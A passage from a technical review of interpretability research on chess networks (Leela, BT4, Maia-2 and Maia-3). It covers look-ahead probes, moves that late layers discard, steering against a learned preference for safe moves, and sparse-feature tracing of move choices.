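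Jenner replied that these problems may be so hard that Leela often chooses the correct first move because it looks natural, without finding the reason it works. The original study's filter was meant to avoid such cases, because a move the small network missed was less likely to be a lucky guess. Jenner also thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

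The two sets of results are compatible. Leela can get the first move of many composed problems right without finding the mate, and still use future moves in puzzles that suit it better. The win predictions also do less damage to Jenner's claim than they might seem to, because the later version of the paper reports that its findings also apply to Leela's value output. In the selected puzzles, then, Leela's evaluation does depend on future moves. Researchers could compare the results directly by measuring Leela's predicted chance of winning on those 22,500 puzzles and checking whether it drops when they patch the third move's target square.

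In the same discussion, the commenter suggested an experiment to separate the two explanations. Researchers would train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced checkmate, leaving one tactic out of only the checkmate-prediction examples. A network that looks ahead should still recognise mates that use this tactic, because it could follow the moves it knows to the final position. Jenner expected a very narrow tactic to transfer even without look-ahead, especially if the two outputs shared most of the network, so the result would depend on how broad the missing tactic was.

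There is more direct evidence of planning in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network with a memory that it updates three times before each move. For each square, linear probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, giving the network 15 extra updates, the decoded plans became more accurate. In some examples, the plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The researchers then edited the plans by adding the probes' vectors to the network's activations. In 200 levels with a short and a long route, this made the player take the long route in 90% to 99% of cases,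 depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors. Similar edits to the planned box pushes succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases. Jenner told Filan that his group had no result in which adding a probe's vectors to Leela's activations changed its move. In the knight puzzle, such an experiment would replace Rh4 with another third move in Leela's activations and test whether Leela switched to the first move that prepares the new third move.

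## Correct moves that Leela finds and then discards

Jenner's group studied puzzles that Leela solves. When Leela gets a puzzle wrong, it may never have found the right move, or it may have ranked that move first partway through the forward pass and then dropped it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated this by working out which move Leela would play at each layer. An expanded version of the paper, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adds experiments on why Leela drops correct moves. Sandmann's group used the same network as Jenner's, but mostly in its original form, which takes earlier positions as input along with the current one. To supply those positions, they replayed the game that each puzzle came from.

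### Reading a move from every layer

The researchers used the logit lens, which is harder to apply to Leela because of layer normalisation. This operation (LN below) shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned constant (a bias).

Many transformers normalise only a copy of the residual stream before each step of computation. The stream itself remains a running sum, so a researcher can take it at any layer, normalise it once and apply the output layer. Leela normalises the stream itself, twice in every layer:

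h′ = LN(αh + attention(h))

h_next = LN(αh′ + feedforward(h′))

The feed-forward step processes each square separately, and α is a constant of about 2.34 that keeps training stable. The layers are numbered 0 to 14, so activations taken after layer 5 have yet to go through 18 normalisations. The output layer was trained on activations that had been through all of them.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore send the activations through the remaining layers with every attention and feed-forward output set to zero. They keep the normalisations and their learned scales but remove the biases, which would add a contribution from the later layers. In a network that normalises only copies of the activations, the same procedure gives the ordinary logit lens. Keeping the biases changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

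Other researchers train a separate decoder for each layer to predict the network's final output. That would be a poor choice here, because the training would penalise the disagreements between layers that the study is meant to find.

### Strength by layer

The researchers treated each layer's policy as a separate player and held a tournament in which every player always chose its most probable move. Each pair played 400 games, playing each of 200 openings twice with colours swapped. They set the rating scale by fixing the Leela policy tested by Ruoss's group at 2292.

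| Policy read after | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 351 | 609 | 730 | 993 | 1030 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly at first, then by only 124 points between layers 5 and 11. The last three layers add 1,151 points. The final layer alone adds 598, which gives it an expected score of about 97% against the layer before it. The researchers also had the layers play other bots on Lichess, where the blitz ratings rose in a similar pattern, from 545 at the input to 946 at layer 11 and 2099 at the output.

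During the plateau, the middle layers may compute things that the output layer cannot yet use. In the patching tests by Jenner and colleagues, information about future moves already mattered at layer 10. Head L12H12 passes that information on at layer 12, where strength starts to climb steeply. The timing is consistent with this head contributing to the climb, but layer 12 also contains 23 other heads and a feed-forward step, and most of the climb comes after layer 12.

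In 10,000 positions from games between engines, the early layers' ranking of the legal moves was negatively correlated with the final policy's ranking, and the correlation stayed low until about layer 12. In GPT-2 language models, the corresponding correlation rises almost steadily from layer to layer.

The network's top-ranked move can change several times between layers even when its final choice is correct. In one puzzle, Black mates by sacrificing a knight (Ng3+) and then moving a rook to h6. The knight move ranks first at layer 6 with 27%. Qg1+, a check that loses the queen, ranks first at layers 9 and 10, and the immediate rook move to h6 ranks first at layer 12. The knight move returns to first place at layer 13 with 49% and finishes with 88%.

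### Puzzles solved only by an intermediate layer

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move is Leela's top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the output. To collect difficult examples, they filtered Lichess puzzles much as Jenner's group had, removing those that a small network could solve. They also kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% when shown the position before it, so Leela could follow the winning line once the first move had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that passed similar filters and that Leela solves.

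The researchers found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they checked, including smaller ones with 10 layers. They investigated the cause in only one network.

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning the player's material falls below its starting level at some point in the line. This is only weak evidence that Leela avoids sacrifices, because the filter already favours sacrifices.

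Leela's value output favours the position after the correct move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, but evaluating that position takes a separate forward pass with the move already played. In the puzzle position itself, Leela gives on average a 21.6% chance of winning, 42.1% of drawing and 36.3% of losing. After the correct move, the average chance of winning rises to 75.6%. Leela therefore usually detects the win one move later, but this doesn't establish that it had detected the win while choosing its move.

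The researchers have an explanation for the low figure. The value output learns to predict the results of games played by Leela, so it should allow for Leela's own mistakes. If it does, the value V of a position s should be close to the average value of the positions its policy leads to:

V(s) ≈ Σ π(m) V(s after m)

where π(m) is the probability of move m. For the chance of winning in forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side averages 23.0%, close to the direct prediction of 21.6%. The correct move contributes more than half of it, with an average probability of 16.9% and a 75.7% chance of winning afterwards (0.169 × 0.757 ≈ 0.128). A low predicted chance of winning is therefore what we would expect if Leela found the move but was unlikely to play it. We would expect the same if it had never found the move, so the value output can't settle the question.

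### A mate in two that disappears

In one puzzle where Leela finds the correct move and then discards it, Black can force mate in two moves, starting with the queen sacrifice Qxf1+. The table shows how the probabilities change.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qxf1+ (mates) | 45.7% | 47.9% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Qxh2+ | 23.8% | 31.0% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
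| Qxg3+ | 15.0% | 12.3% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 11.0% | 0.2% |
| Qd7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Qc8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

The correct move has the highest probability starting at layer 0, but this probably doesn't mean that the network has found the mate. Layer 0 gives 98% of its probability to the queen's four captures, and the other three are serious mistakes. An early layer that simply favours captures will often favour a puzzle's solution by coincidence. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so some may count as forgotten only because an early layer favoured captures.

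Layer 12 provides better evidence. It almost eliminates Qxh2+ and raises Qxf1+ to 88%, so by then the network seems to distinguish the sacrifice that works from one that doesn't. The last two layers then switch to the queen retreats Qc8 and Qd7. Stockfish puts Black nearly five pawns behind after either move.

To test whether look-ahead contributes to Qxf1+, the researchers zeroed the attention weight in L12H12 that carries information from the third move's target square to f1. The final probability of Qxf1+ fell from 5.8% to 1.0%, a drop of 1.79 in log odds. Information about the mating move therefore still supports Qxf1+ at the output, but not strongly enough for Leela to play it.

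The researchers repeated the main tests from the original look-ahead study on all the forgotten puzzles. The results were similar, but the effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. In 5,597 puzzles suitable for activation patching, the target squares of the first and third moves again mattered much more than other squares. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6% of puzzles, zeroing that weight had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. The probes reached at most 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, although accuracy also fell on an untrained network. Of four other heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead, L12H17 and L13H3 behaved like L12H12, while L11H10 and L11H13 had no visible effect.

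These tests measure how much look-ahead supports the correct move at the output, where Leela already ranks another move higher. A further test examines more directly whether Leela finds the correct move by looking ahead and then discards it. The researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still first at layer 13. Zeroing the L12H12 weight removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed all the head's other weights. Also zeroing the corresponding weight in L13H3 raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%.

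These figures are lower bounds, because information about future moves may reach the first move's square by other routes. But in more than half of even these selected puzzles, the experiment doesn't show that the layer-13 choice depends on look-ahead. Also, the correct move still ranks first at layer 13 in only 3,781 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles (44%). In the others, it lost its lead earlier.

### A late preference for safe play

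Sandmann and colleagues propose that Leela's late layers favour safe moves, because in most positions a sacrifice is a mistake. To measure such a preference, they used the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation formula, as McGrath's group had. For each legal move m, they calculated how much the move changes a concept c, then averaged the changes using the move probabilities π of layer ℓ:

Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

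The result is the expected change in the concept if the layer chose the move. As an invented example, suppose the only legal moves are a sacrifice that lowers the player's king safety by 10 centipawns and a retreat that raises it by 20. If a layer gives the sacrifice a probability of 80%, its preference is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 20 = −4. If a later layer gives the sacrifice only 20%, its preference is +14.

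The researchers calculated these preferences for 10,000 positions from engine games. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the policy favours these attacking moves less and increasingly favours moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

This trend could also reflect better play, because playing strength rises most steeply in the same layers, and a stronger player may well attack less recklessly in ordinary positions. Stockfish's terms are only stand-ins for whatever Leela represents. They measure the position immediately after a move, when a sound sacrifice and a blunder can look much the same.

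### Steering against safety

To test whether the preference affects Leela's moves, the researchers steered the network. For each concept and layer, they calculated the gradient of the final policy's preference, which is the direction in activation space that raises the preference fastest. They averaged it over all 64 squares and 10,000 positions and scaled the result to length 1, giving a vector v. They then changed the activations h on every square:

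h′ = h + α × (average length of h) × v

Here α is the steering strength, unrelated to the constant in the normalisation formulas. A negative value reduces the preference. At α = −0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation vector. Because this is a large change, the researchers also tested 50 random directions.

They used the 10,000 puzzles from Ruoss's study, of which the unsteered network solves 88.6%. They chose the steering strength on a random half of the puzzles, measured the solve rate on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits. The best result came from reducing the influence of the opponent's threats at layer 13, which raised the solve rate to 92.4%. For three of the four safety-related concepts, steering against safety did much better than steering in random directions at every layer. Steering against the fourth, the safety of Leela's own king,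 helped only in the last layers.

With α fixed at −0.5, steering against concern for the opponent's threats led Leela to solve 519 additional puzzles and fail 129 that it had solved before. The researchers then applied the same setting to the set of forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose it. After they removed 53 puzzles that appeared in both sets, Leela solved 71.7% of the rest with steering.

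This is strong evidence that the steered direction influences whether Leela plays these moves, but weaker evidence that steering uncovers solutions the network had already found. In the general set, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles but also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that the general set contains roughly 450 forgotten puzzles and 700 that no layer solved. About 280 of the 519 gains were therefore forgotten puzzles, and about 240 were puzzles for which the lens had never shown the correct move.

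There are two possible explanations for those 240. The preference for safety might hold back a correct move at every layer, so that it never ranks first. Or steering might just make Leela more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are so often sacrifices and checks. The higher recovery rate for forgotten puzzles doesn't rule out the second explanation, because the correct move was already a strong candidate in those puzzles. Having the steered network play full games would be a useful test. If steering only made it more aggressive, it should play worse in ordinary positions.

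The researchers also checked whether a concept such as the opponent's threats merely identifies captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves. They measured how well each of 31 concepts separates these types of move, and found that this correlated moderately with how well steering the concept works (0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles). Three of the four safety-related concepts still worked clearly better than the trend among the other 27 would predict. Steering therefore does more than favour certain types of move, though the check doesn't rule out that it favours risky moves in general.

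Steering in early layers supports the idea of a late override. When steered at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king, Leela solved 92.1% of the puzzles, almost as many as with the best late setting. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this setting recovered, the correct move's probability hardly changed in the middle layers, and about three quarters of its gain in log odds came from the final layer. If steering had worked by helping Leela find better moves, that probability should have risen in the middle layers.

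### What training would have rewarded

If the search that supplied Leela's training targets preferred safe moves in these positions, discarding the correct move would match those targets. To check this, the researchers ran the same kind of search, with the original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, which was also the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, layer 13's policy was closer to the search target than Leela's output was, as measured by the training loss.

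The training objective would have rewarded the solution, but the puzzle positions probably never occurred in Leela's training games. The researchers suggest that Leela learned a preference that works well in its training positions and applies it to puzzles where it fails.

Leela's normal search corrects most of these failures. The table shows how often the full engine plays the correct first move when the search takes its move probabilities from the output or from layer 13. The number of nodes is the size of the search. With one node, the engine plays the policy's first choice.

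| Puzzles and policy | 1 node | 8 nodes | 32 nodes | 128 nodes | 800 nodes | 2,048 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten, output | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten, layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved, output | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Solved, layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

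Search can correct the mistake because it evaluates the position after the sacrifice, which Leela usually rates as winning. The override lowers the probability that the policy gives the sacrifice, so the full engine takes longer to find the move but seldom misses it.

### What the final layer gains and loses

The figures for a single node partly reflect how the researchers chose the puzzles, since by definition the output fails every forgotten puzzle and solves every solved one. Combining the two sets gives a fairer picture of the final layer. It drops the correct move in 3,781 forgotten puzzles where layer 13 ranked that move first, but it finds the correct move in about 5,500 solved puzzles where layer 13 ranked a different move first. Across both sets, the output solves 73% of the puzzles and layer 13 solves 68%. Removing the final layer would therefore make Leela worse at these puzzles,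 and would also lower its rating in games by almost 600 points.

Any layer that re-evaluates moves will replace some correct ones with mistakes, so forgotten puzzles don't by themselves require a special mechanism. Some are close calls. In one, the output gives the mating queen sacrifice 35.99% and a pawn move 36.12%. In another, the network gives the winning rook sacrifice 88% at layer 10, then settles on a rook check that Stockfish evaluates as about equal. The case for a preference for safety depends on which moves Leela chooses instead. It replaces the solution with a quiet move in 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and steering against safety recovers most of them.

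The experiments don't show which components in the last layers favour safe moves, or how those components outweigh the information from L12H12. Answering these questions requires following the computation in more detail, as *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* does for a checkmate that another Leela network misses.

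## Tracing Leela's move choice through sparse features

Earlier ablations of Leela targeted squares and attention heads that researchers already had some reason to think mattered. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (April 2026), Lin and colleagues try to follow the choice of a move through every layer, using features learned from the network's own activations. They study BT4, a Leela network with 15 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and 1,024 activations per square. It is larger than the network Jenner's group examined. With a single forward pass per move, BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

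### Two kinds of replacement layer

A single neuron in one of BT4's feed-forward steps may respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers train a transcoder for each step, with features that are easier to label. For an input x on one square, it computes

z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

The entries of z are the feature activations. Top-K keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_D is the direction that one feature adds to the output, so ŷ is a weighted sum of 30 directions plus a constant. Training brings ŷ close to the step's true output.

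Transcoders alone can't explain how information gets from one square to another. The usual method of tracing effects through them treats the attention patterns as constants, so it doesn't explain why one token attended to another (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). The original attention heads are also hard to label. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite an attempt that failed for more than 90% of the heads in GPT-2. They argue that one head can do several jobs and several heads can share one.

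Their solution, which Lin's group adapts to BT4, is to replace the heads with thousands of much simpler ones. Each reads a single number from every square and writes in a single direction w_O. Its activation on square i is

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_V · x_j)

where A_ij is the attention that square i pays to square j, calculated from queries and keys as in an ordinary head. The head adds z_i w_O to the output on square i, and again only 30 heads are active on each square. Lin and colleagues call these heads features too.

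Suppose, for example, that an attention feature is active on h7. It gives a weight of 0.6 to d3, where w_V · x is 5, and a total weight of 0.4 to other squares, where w_V · x is 0.5. The activation is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 3.2, of which 3.0 comes from d3. The researchers can see both where the feature is active and which square most of its activation came from.

The dictionaries contain 491,520 features, with 16,384 of each of the two kinds in each of 15 layers. In any position, 30 features of each kind are active on each of the 64 squares in every layer, which makes 57,600 activations.

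### Testing a feature's label

Researchers label a feature by looking at the squares where it is most active. Lin's group tested some of these labels by writing rules that a program can check. A rule's precision is the share of the feature's active squares that satisfy it, and its recall is the share of squares satisfying it where the feature is active.

A first-layer transcoder feature labelled "opponent's knight" has a precision and recall of 100%. A last-layer feature labelled "source square", meaning the starting square of the network's preferred move, has a precision of 88.0% but a recall of only 1.7%. When it is active, it is usually on a source square, but it is inactive on more than 98% of source squares. The label is therefore too broad, and the feature must respond to a narrower class of source squares, perhaps those of one kind of piece. Lin's group attributes such cases to feature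 splitting, in which the dictionary divides one concept among many specialised features. We would therefore learn little about how the network represents source squares in general by ablating this feature.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues had already faced this problem in 2024, when they used Chess-GPT to compare sparse autoencoders in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They combined precision P and recall R into F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which would be 1 for BT4's knight feature and 0.03 for its source-square feature. Their "coverage" score is the highest F1 that any feature reaches for each combination of piece and square, averaged over all combinations. For their "board reconstruction" score, they predicted a piece on a square whenever any feature that detects it with at least 95% precision was active, then compared the predicted boards with the real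 ones.

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, Chess-GPT | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes, Chess-GPT | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Reconstruction can succeed where coverage is low because several narrow features can together detect nearly every knight on f3, even if each detects it only in certain positions. Larger dictionaries also scored better, a difference that the standard measures of the time didn't show. But the scores depend on a list of properties that people chose, and they don't test whether the features influence moves. In Davis's experiments, edits based on autoencoder features hardly changed the model's choices. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses a similar check, with 93 labelled chess concepts, before steering features in Maia-2.

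Lin's group also checked only 21 features, chosen to illustrate different categories, so we can't tell from their table what share of the half a million features have a clear meaning. In May 2026, Monroe and colleagues published a fairer sample from Maia-3. They trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on two middle layers and tried to describe the first 20 features of each layer, which are in arbitrary order. Of the 38 descriptions in the paper, six are "not interpretable" and one is only partly interpretable. The others include an enemy knight pinned by a bishop and a king in danger of mate on the back rank. These descriptions are based on the positions where each feature is most active, so their recall is unknown. Monroe's group also did not test whether the features affect Maia-3's moves.

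A program can also search for feature labels. For a model that plays Othello on a 6 × 6 board, Zhang (2026) fitted decision trees that predict each feature's activity from hand-written facts about the game. In the first transcoder layer, the trees predicted 58.1% of features with an F1 above 0.99. Applying this method to chess would require a much longer list of facts.

Lin's group also asked three players, with ratings of over 2100, 2000 and 1000, to score how consistently each feature responds to the same thing, from 1 to 5, without knowing which kind of feature it was. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and ordinary neurons 2.05. The attention features may have scored lower because the players could not see which squares their activations came from. The scores are good evidence that people find patterns more easily in transcoder features than in neurons.

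### Building a pathway for a move

One way to find features related to a plan is to make the training look for them. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, used pairs of positions from an earlier, convolutional Leela network. As in Schut's work, one position comes from the search's preferred line and the other from an inferior line with the same starting position. The autoencoder divides its features into a common set c and a differentiating set d, and its training loss includes the term

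‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

where + marks the preferred line, − the inferior one, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The first part is zero when the common features are the same in both lines. The second is zero when no differentiating feature is active in both.

The examples, which Poupart says were cherry-picked, include a feature that seems to mark rook threats and another related to protecting the king. A probe that used the differentiating features to tell preferred lines from inferior ones had an F1 of only 0.566, compared with 0.537 using the common features and about 0.5 for random guessing. (Poupart writes that the common features did better, but the table shows the opposite.) Both sets of features therefore separated the lines poorly, and Poupart didn't test whether any feature affects the choice of move.

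Lin and colleagues start from the effect on the move. They let the network run normally up to some layer, then change the residual stream h:

h′ = h + α × a × w

In this formula, a is a feature's activation and w is its output direction. Setting α = −1 subtracts exactly what the feature contributed. The network then finishes the forward pass, and the change in the move's probability is the feature's effect on that move. The researchers repeat this for every active feature and keep those with the largest effects, 200 in their main case study.

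To connect these features, the researchers switch off one at a time and measure the percentage change in the activation of each later feature. If the change exceeds 10%, they draw an arrow between the two. They then group features with similar meanings by hand and call the result a reasoning pathway for the move.

The choice of α wasn't critical in a test of 100 positions. Varying α from −2 to 2 for ten random features in each position changed the move's probability almost linearly (average correlation 0.96). But like ablation, the method can miss duplicated information, so two features that back each other up can both be missing from the pathway.

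### A missed mate in one

In the main case study, White can checkmate with Qxh7+. The queen captures a pawn next to the black king, and White's bishop on d3 protects the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, behind the pawn capture fxg7+ at 35.8% and just ahead of Qxd7 at 26.1%. Such mistakes are rare for BT4, which solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles.

The mate depends on the bishop, and the pathway for Qxh7+ contains three attention features, in different layers, that carry information from d3 to h7. Cutting this connection in all three lowered the probability of Qxh7+ from 28.75% to 23.35%, or by 0.28 in log odds. The features therefore contribute only slightly to the move. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution instead (α = −2) lowered the probability to 0.7%, a fall of 4.05 in log odds.

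They suggest that the difference arises because many layers carry copies of the same information. Consistent with this, the three features write in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random features. The stronger subtraction may therefore also cancel what other features contributed, but it may also overshoot and leave an unnatural signal that the bishop does not control h7. A random-vector control would help distinguish these explanations.

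Black's rook on f7 would defend h7 if Black's knight on g7 were not in the way. An attention feature in the first layer marks, with 99.3% precision, squares that an opposing rook defends along its rank. In this position it is active on g7 but not on h7. The researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook also defended the pawn there. The probability of Qxh7+ fell to 9.32%, a drop of 1.37 in log odds. Four later features on h7, including one for queen checks with a bishop's support, switched off, and a feature for squares where the queen could give mate lost 31.5% of its activation. These features are all relevant to whether the mate works, so the intervention seems to have changed what BT4 computes about the rook's defence, rather than just disturbing the network.

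The third finding is meant to explain why BT4 hesitates. White's pawn on g2 takes no part in the mate, yet removing it from the board makes BT4 almost certain of the right move. Switching off the first-layer feature that detects the pawn has nearly the same effect:

| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | Pawn feature on g2 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ (mate) | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
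| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

The agreement between the last two columns shows that BT4 represents the pawn with this feature, but not why the pawn matters, so the researchers looked at later features. Switching off the pawn feature reduced a "queen exchange" feature on h3 by 37%, which tends to be more active when White's queen is protected (correlation 0.52). They conclude that the pawn leads BT4 to represent its queen and king as safe, which biases it towards cautious moves and away from an immediate win.

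Direct tests of these steps had small effects. Subtracting twice the queen-exchange feature's contribution raised the probability of Qxh7+ by 3.62 percentage points, compared with 63 points for removing the pawn. Another feature marks squares where an opposing rook or queen may soon give check, and without the pawn feature its activation moves from g2 to g7. Copying this activation to g7 on the original board lowered the probability of fxg7+ by 3.2 points, compared with 36 for removing the pawn. Most of the pawn's effect on these moves must therefore come through other paths in the network.

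The network's scores before the softmax suggest a simpler explanation. Removing the pawn raises the score of Qxh7+ by 1.55, but lowers fxg7+ by 4.55 and Qxd7 by 3.37. Those two drops alone would raise the mate's probability to about 73%. The lower scores may be correct, because removing the pawn leaves White's queen unprotected and opens the file in front of White's king. On this reading, the pawn makes the alternatives reasonable, and BT4's mistake is failing to score a mate far above a reasonable move. The case is compatible with the preference for safety that Sandmann's group proposed, but it doesn't identify late components that produce that preference.

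The paper also builds a pathway for the knight sacrifice on g6 from Jenner's study. The pathway includes features for the black pawn's defence of g6 and for a rook attack on h4, where White will give mate two moves later. Attention features then carry information from h4 back to g6, as L12H12 does in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. The pathway adds detail to the account of look-ahead, but Lin's group doesn't confirm it with targeted interventions like those in the main case.

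### Separate features for separate moves

The three candidate moves in the case study depend mostly on different features. To test whether this is typical, the researchers took the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's top two moves and calculated

overlap = (features in both sets) / (features in either set)

The average overlap was 7.05%, so about 13 of each move's 100 features also appeared in the other move's set. Random features would overlap by 0.17%. The overlap was 8.39% when the two moves' probabilities were within 20 percentage points of each other, 1.63% when they were more than 80 points apart, and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square.

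The researchers then switched off earlier features and measured the effect on later ones. In the positions where BT4 strongly preferred one move, the average effect was 67.1% on features in the same move's pathway and 1.8% on features in the other move's pathway.

They call this parallel reasoning, meaning that within one forward pass, BT4 evaluates different moves using mostly separate features that have little influence on one another. This agrees with Cruz's results on positions with two plausible lines, but neither finding is evidence that the network compares lines internally.

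Some of the separation could come from how it was measured. When the top move leads by more than 80 points, the other move's probability is below 10%. The researchers prefer to analyse moves above 25% because the effects on less likely moves are noisier. A list of the 100 most influential features for such an unlikely move may be partly arbitrary, which would lower the overlap. The paper's notation also treats one feature on two squares as two items. If the overlap score does the same, BT4 could do the same calculation for captures on h7 and d7 and still show no overlap.

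The output layer, which scores a move from its source and target squares, also encourages separation. The researchers measured what share of the features' total effect on a move comes from those two squares. In 1,000 positions, this share rose from layer to layer and approached 100% in the last. The final value follows almost directly from the output layer's design, but the gradual rise shows that earlier layers use information from across the board.

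### What the replacement leaves out

For every transcoder and attention replacement in BT4, the average length of the error is less than 30% of the average length of the true output, and the features explain more than 60% of the variance. The attention replacements in the middle layers do worst.

These two limits are consistent because only the first counts the part of the output that is the same in every position, which a constant can reproduce. Suppose the squared length of the output is 100, of which 77.5 never changes and 22.5 varies. An error with a squared length of 9 is then 30% as long as the output, but its squared length is 40% of the part that varies. In the worst layers, the features could therefore be missing more than a third of what distinguishes one position from another.

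Monroe's group reports a much lower error of 1.6% for Maia-3, but under easier conditions. Their transcoder replaces only the feed-forward steps of two layers, and its reported sparsity of 0.90 presumably means that about 10% of the features are active at once, compared with 0.2% in BT4.

Errors in single layers also don't show how well a fully replaced network would work. Small errors can compound from layer to layer, as *DifFRACT* (2026) notes for an image generator. That study therefore replaced all 32 feed-forward steps together and compared the resulting images with the originals. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that accurate reconstruction and faithful behaviour don't always go together in language models. Lin's group reports errors only for individual layers, so nobody knows how well BT4 would play with the sparse features in place of all the original steps.

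This gap matters more for the claim that pathways capture the "primary computation process" than for the individual interventions. A pathway cannot include anything the features fail to reconstruct, and the case study also keeps only 200 of 57,600 activations (0.35%) for each move. The interventions subtract or copy one feature's contribution while the original network computes the rest, so a change in the move's probability is a real effect on BT4.

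Researchers who trace language models add an error node at every layer and token to represent whatever the features didn't reproduce. The replacement score, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses to compare transcoders, is the share of influence that travels from input to output without passing through any error node. In that comparison, the design with the worst reconstruction still came second because it had 452 features active per token, so the score needs careful interpretation. For BT4, a more direct test would be to replace every layer and count how many of the mate-in-one puzzles the network still solves. Researchers could then keep only the features in a move's pathway and check whether BT4 still chooses that move.

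## One network playing at many strengths and styles

AlphaZero and Leela each have a single policy, trained towards the strongest play. Maia-2 and Maia-3 instead predict human moves, and each uses a single set of weights to produce a different policy for each rating. Researchers can therefore keep the position and the weights fixed, change only the rating, and see what changes inside the network. They can then investigate why a network that finds a good move at one rating blunders at another.

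### How the rating enters Maia-2 and Maia-3

The original Maia was a set of separate networks, one for each range of ratings. Maia-2 is a single network. It groups ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and has a learned vector for each. It receives both players' ratings as input, whereas Chess-GPT has to infer playing strength from the moves.

A convolutional encoder first turns the board into eight 8 × 8 feature maps, and each map becomes one token of 1,024 numbers. A token therefore describes the whole board rather than one square. Two transformer blocks then process the eight tokens. The ratings affect only the attention queries, a design that *Maia-2* (2024) calls skill-aware attention. In each head, the network computes a vector s from the two players' rating vectors and adds it to every query, so token i's attention score for token j becomes

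score = (qᵢ + s)·kⱼ / √d = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + s·kⱼ / √d

The last term is the same for every i, so changing the rating shifts attention toward some feature maps and away from others, whichever token is attending. For example, if a head divides its attention equally between two maps and a higher rating adds 1 to the first map's score, the split becomes 73% to 27%. In the first block, the rating changes only these proportions, not the information in the maps.

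After the second block, the network averages the eight tokens into a final state of 1,024 numbers. A linear output layer converts this state into a score for each move. The output layer is the same for every rating and does not receive the rating directly.

Maia-3 represents each player's rating as a vector of 128 numbers, made by blending two learned vectors according to the rating. Monroe and colleagues attach both players' vectors to each of the 64 square tokens before the first layer. Each token then has 352 numbers, of which 256 describe the ratings and 96 describe the pieces on that square in the current and seven previous positions. The size of the rating vectors made no difference to performance, and a single number per player could carry the same information. Because the rating enters together with the board, it can affect every later step of the computation, not just the queries.

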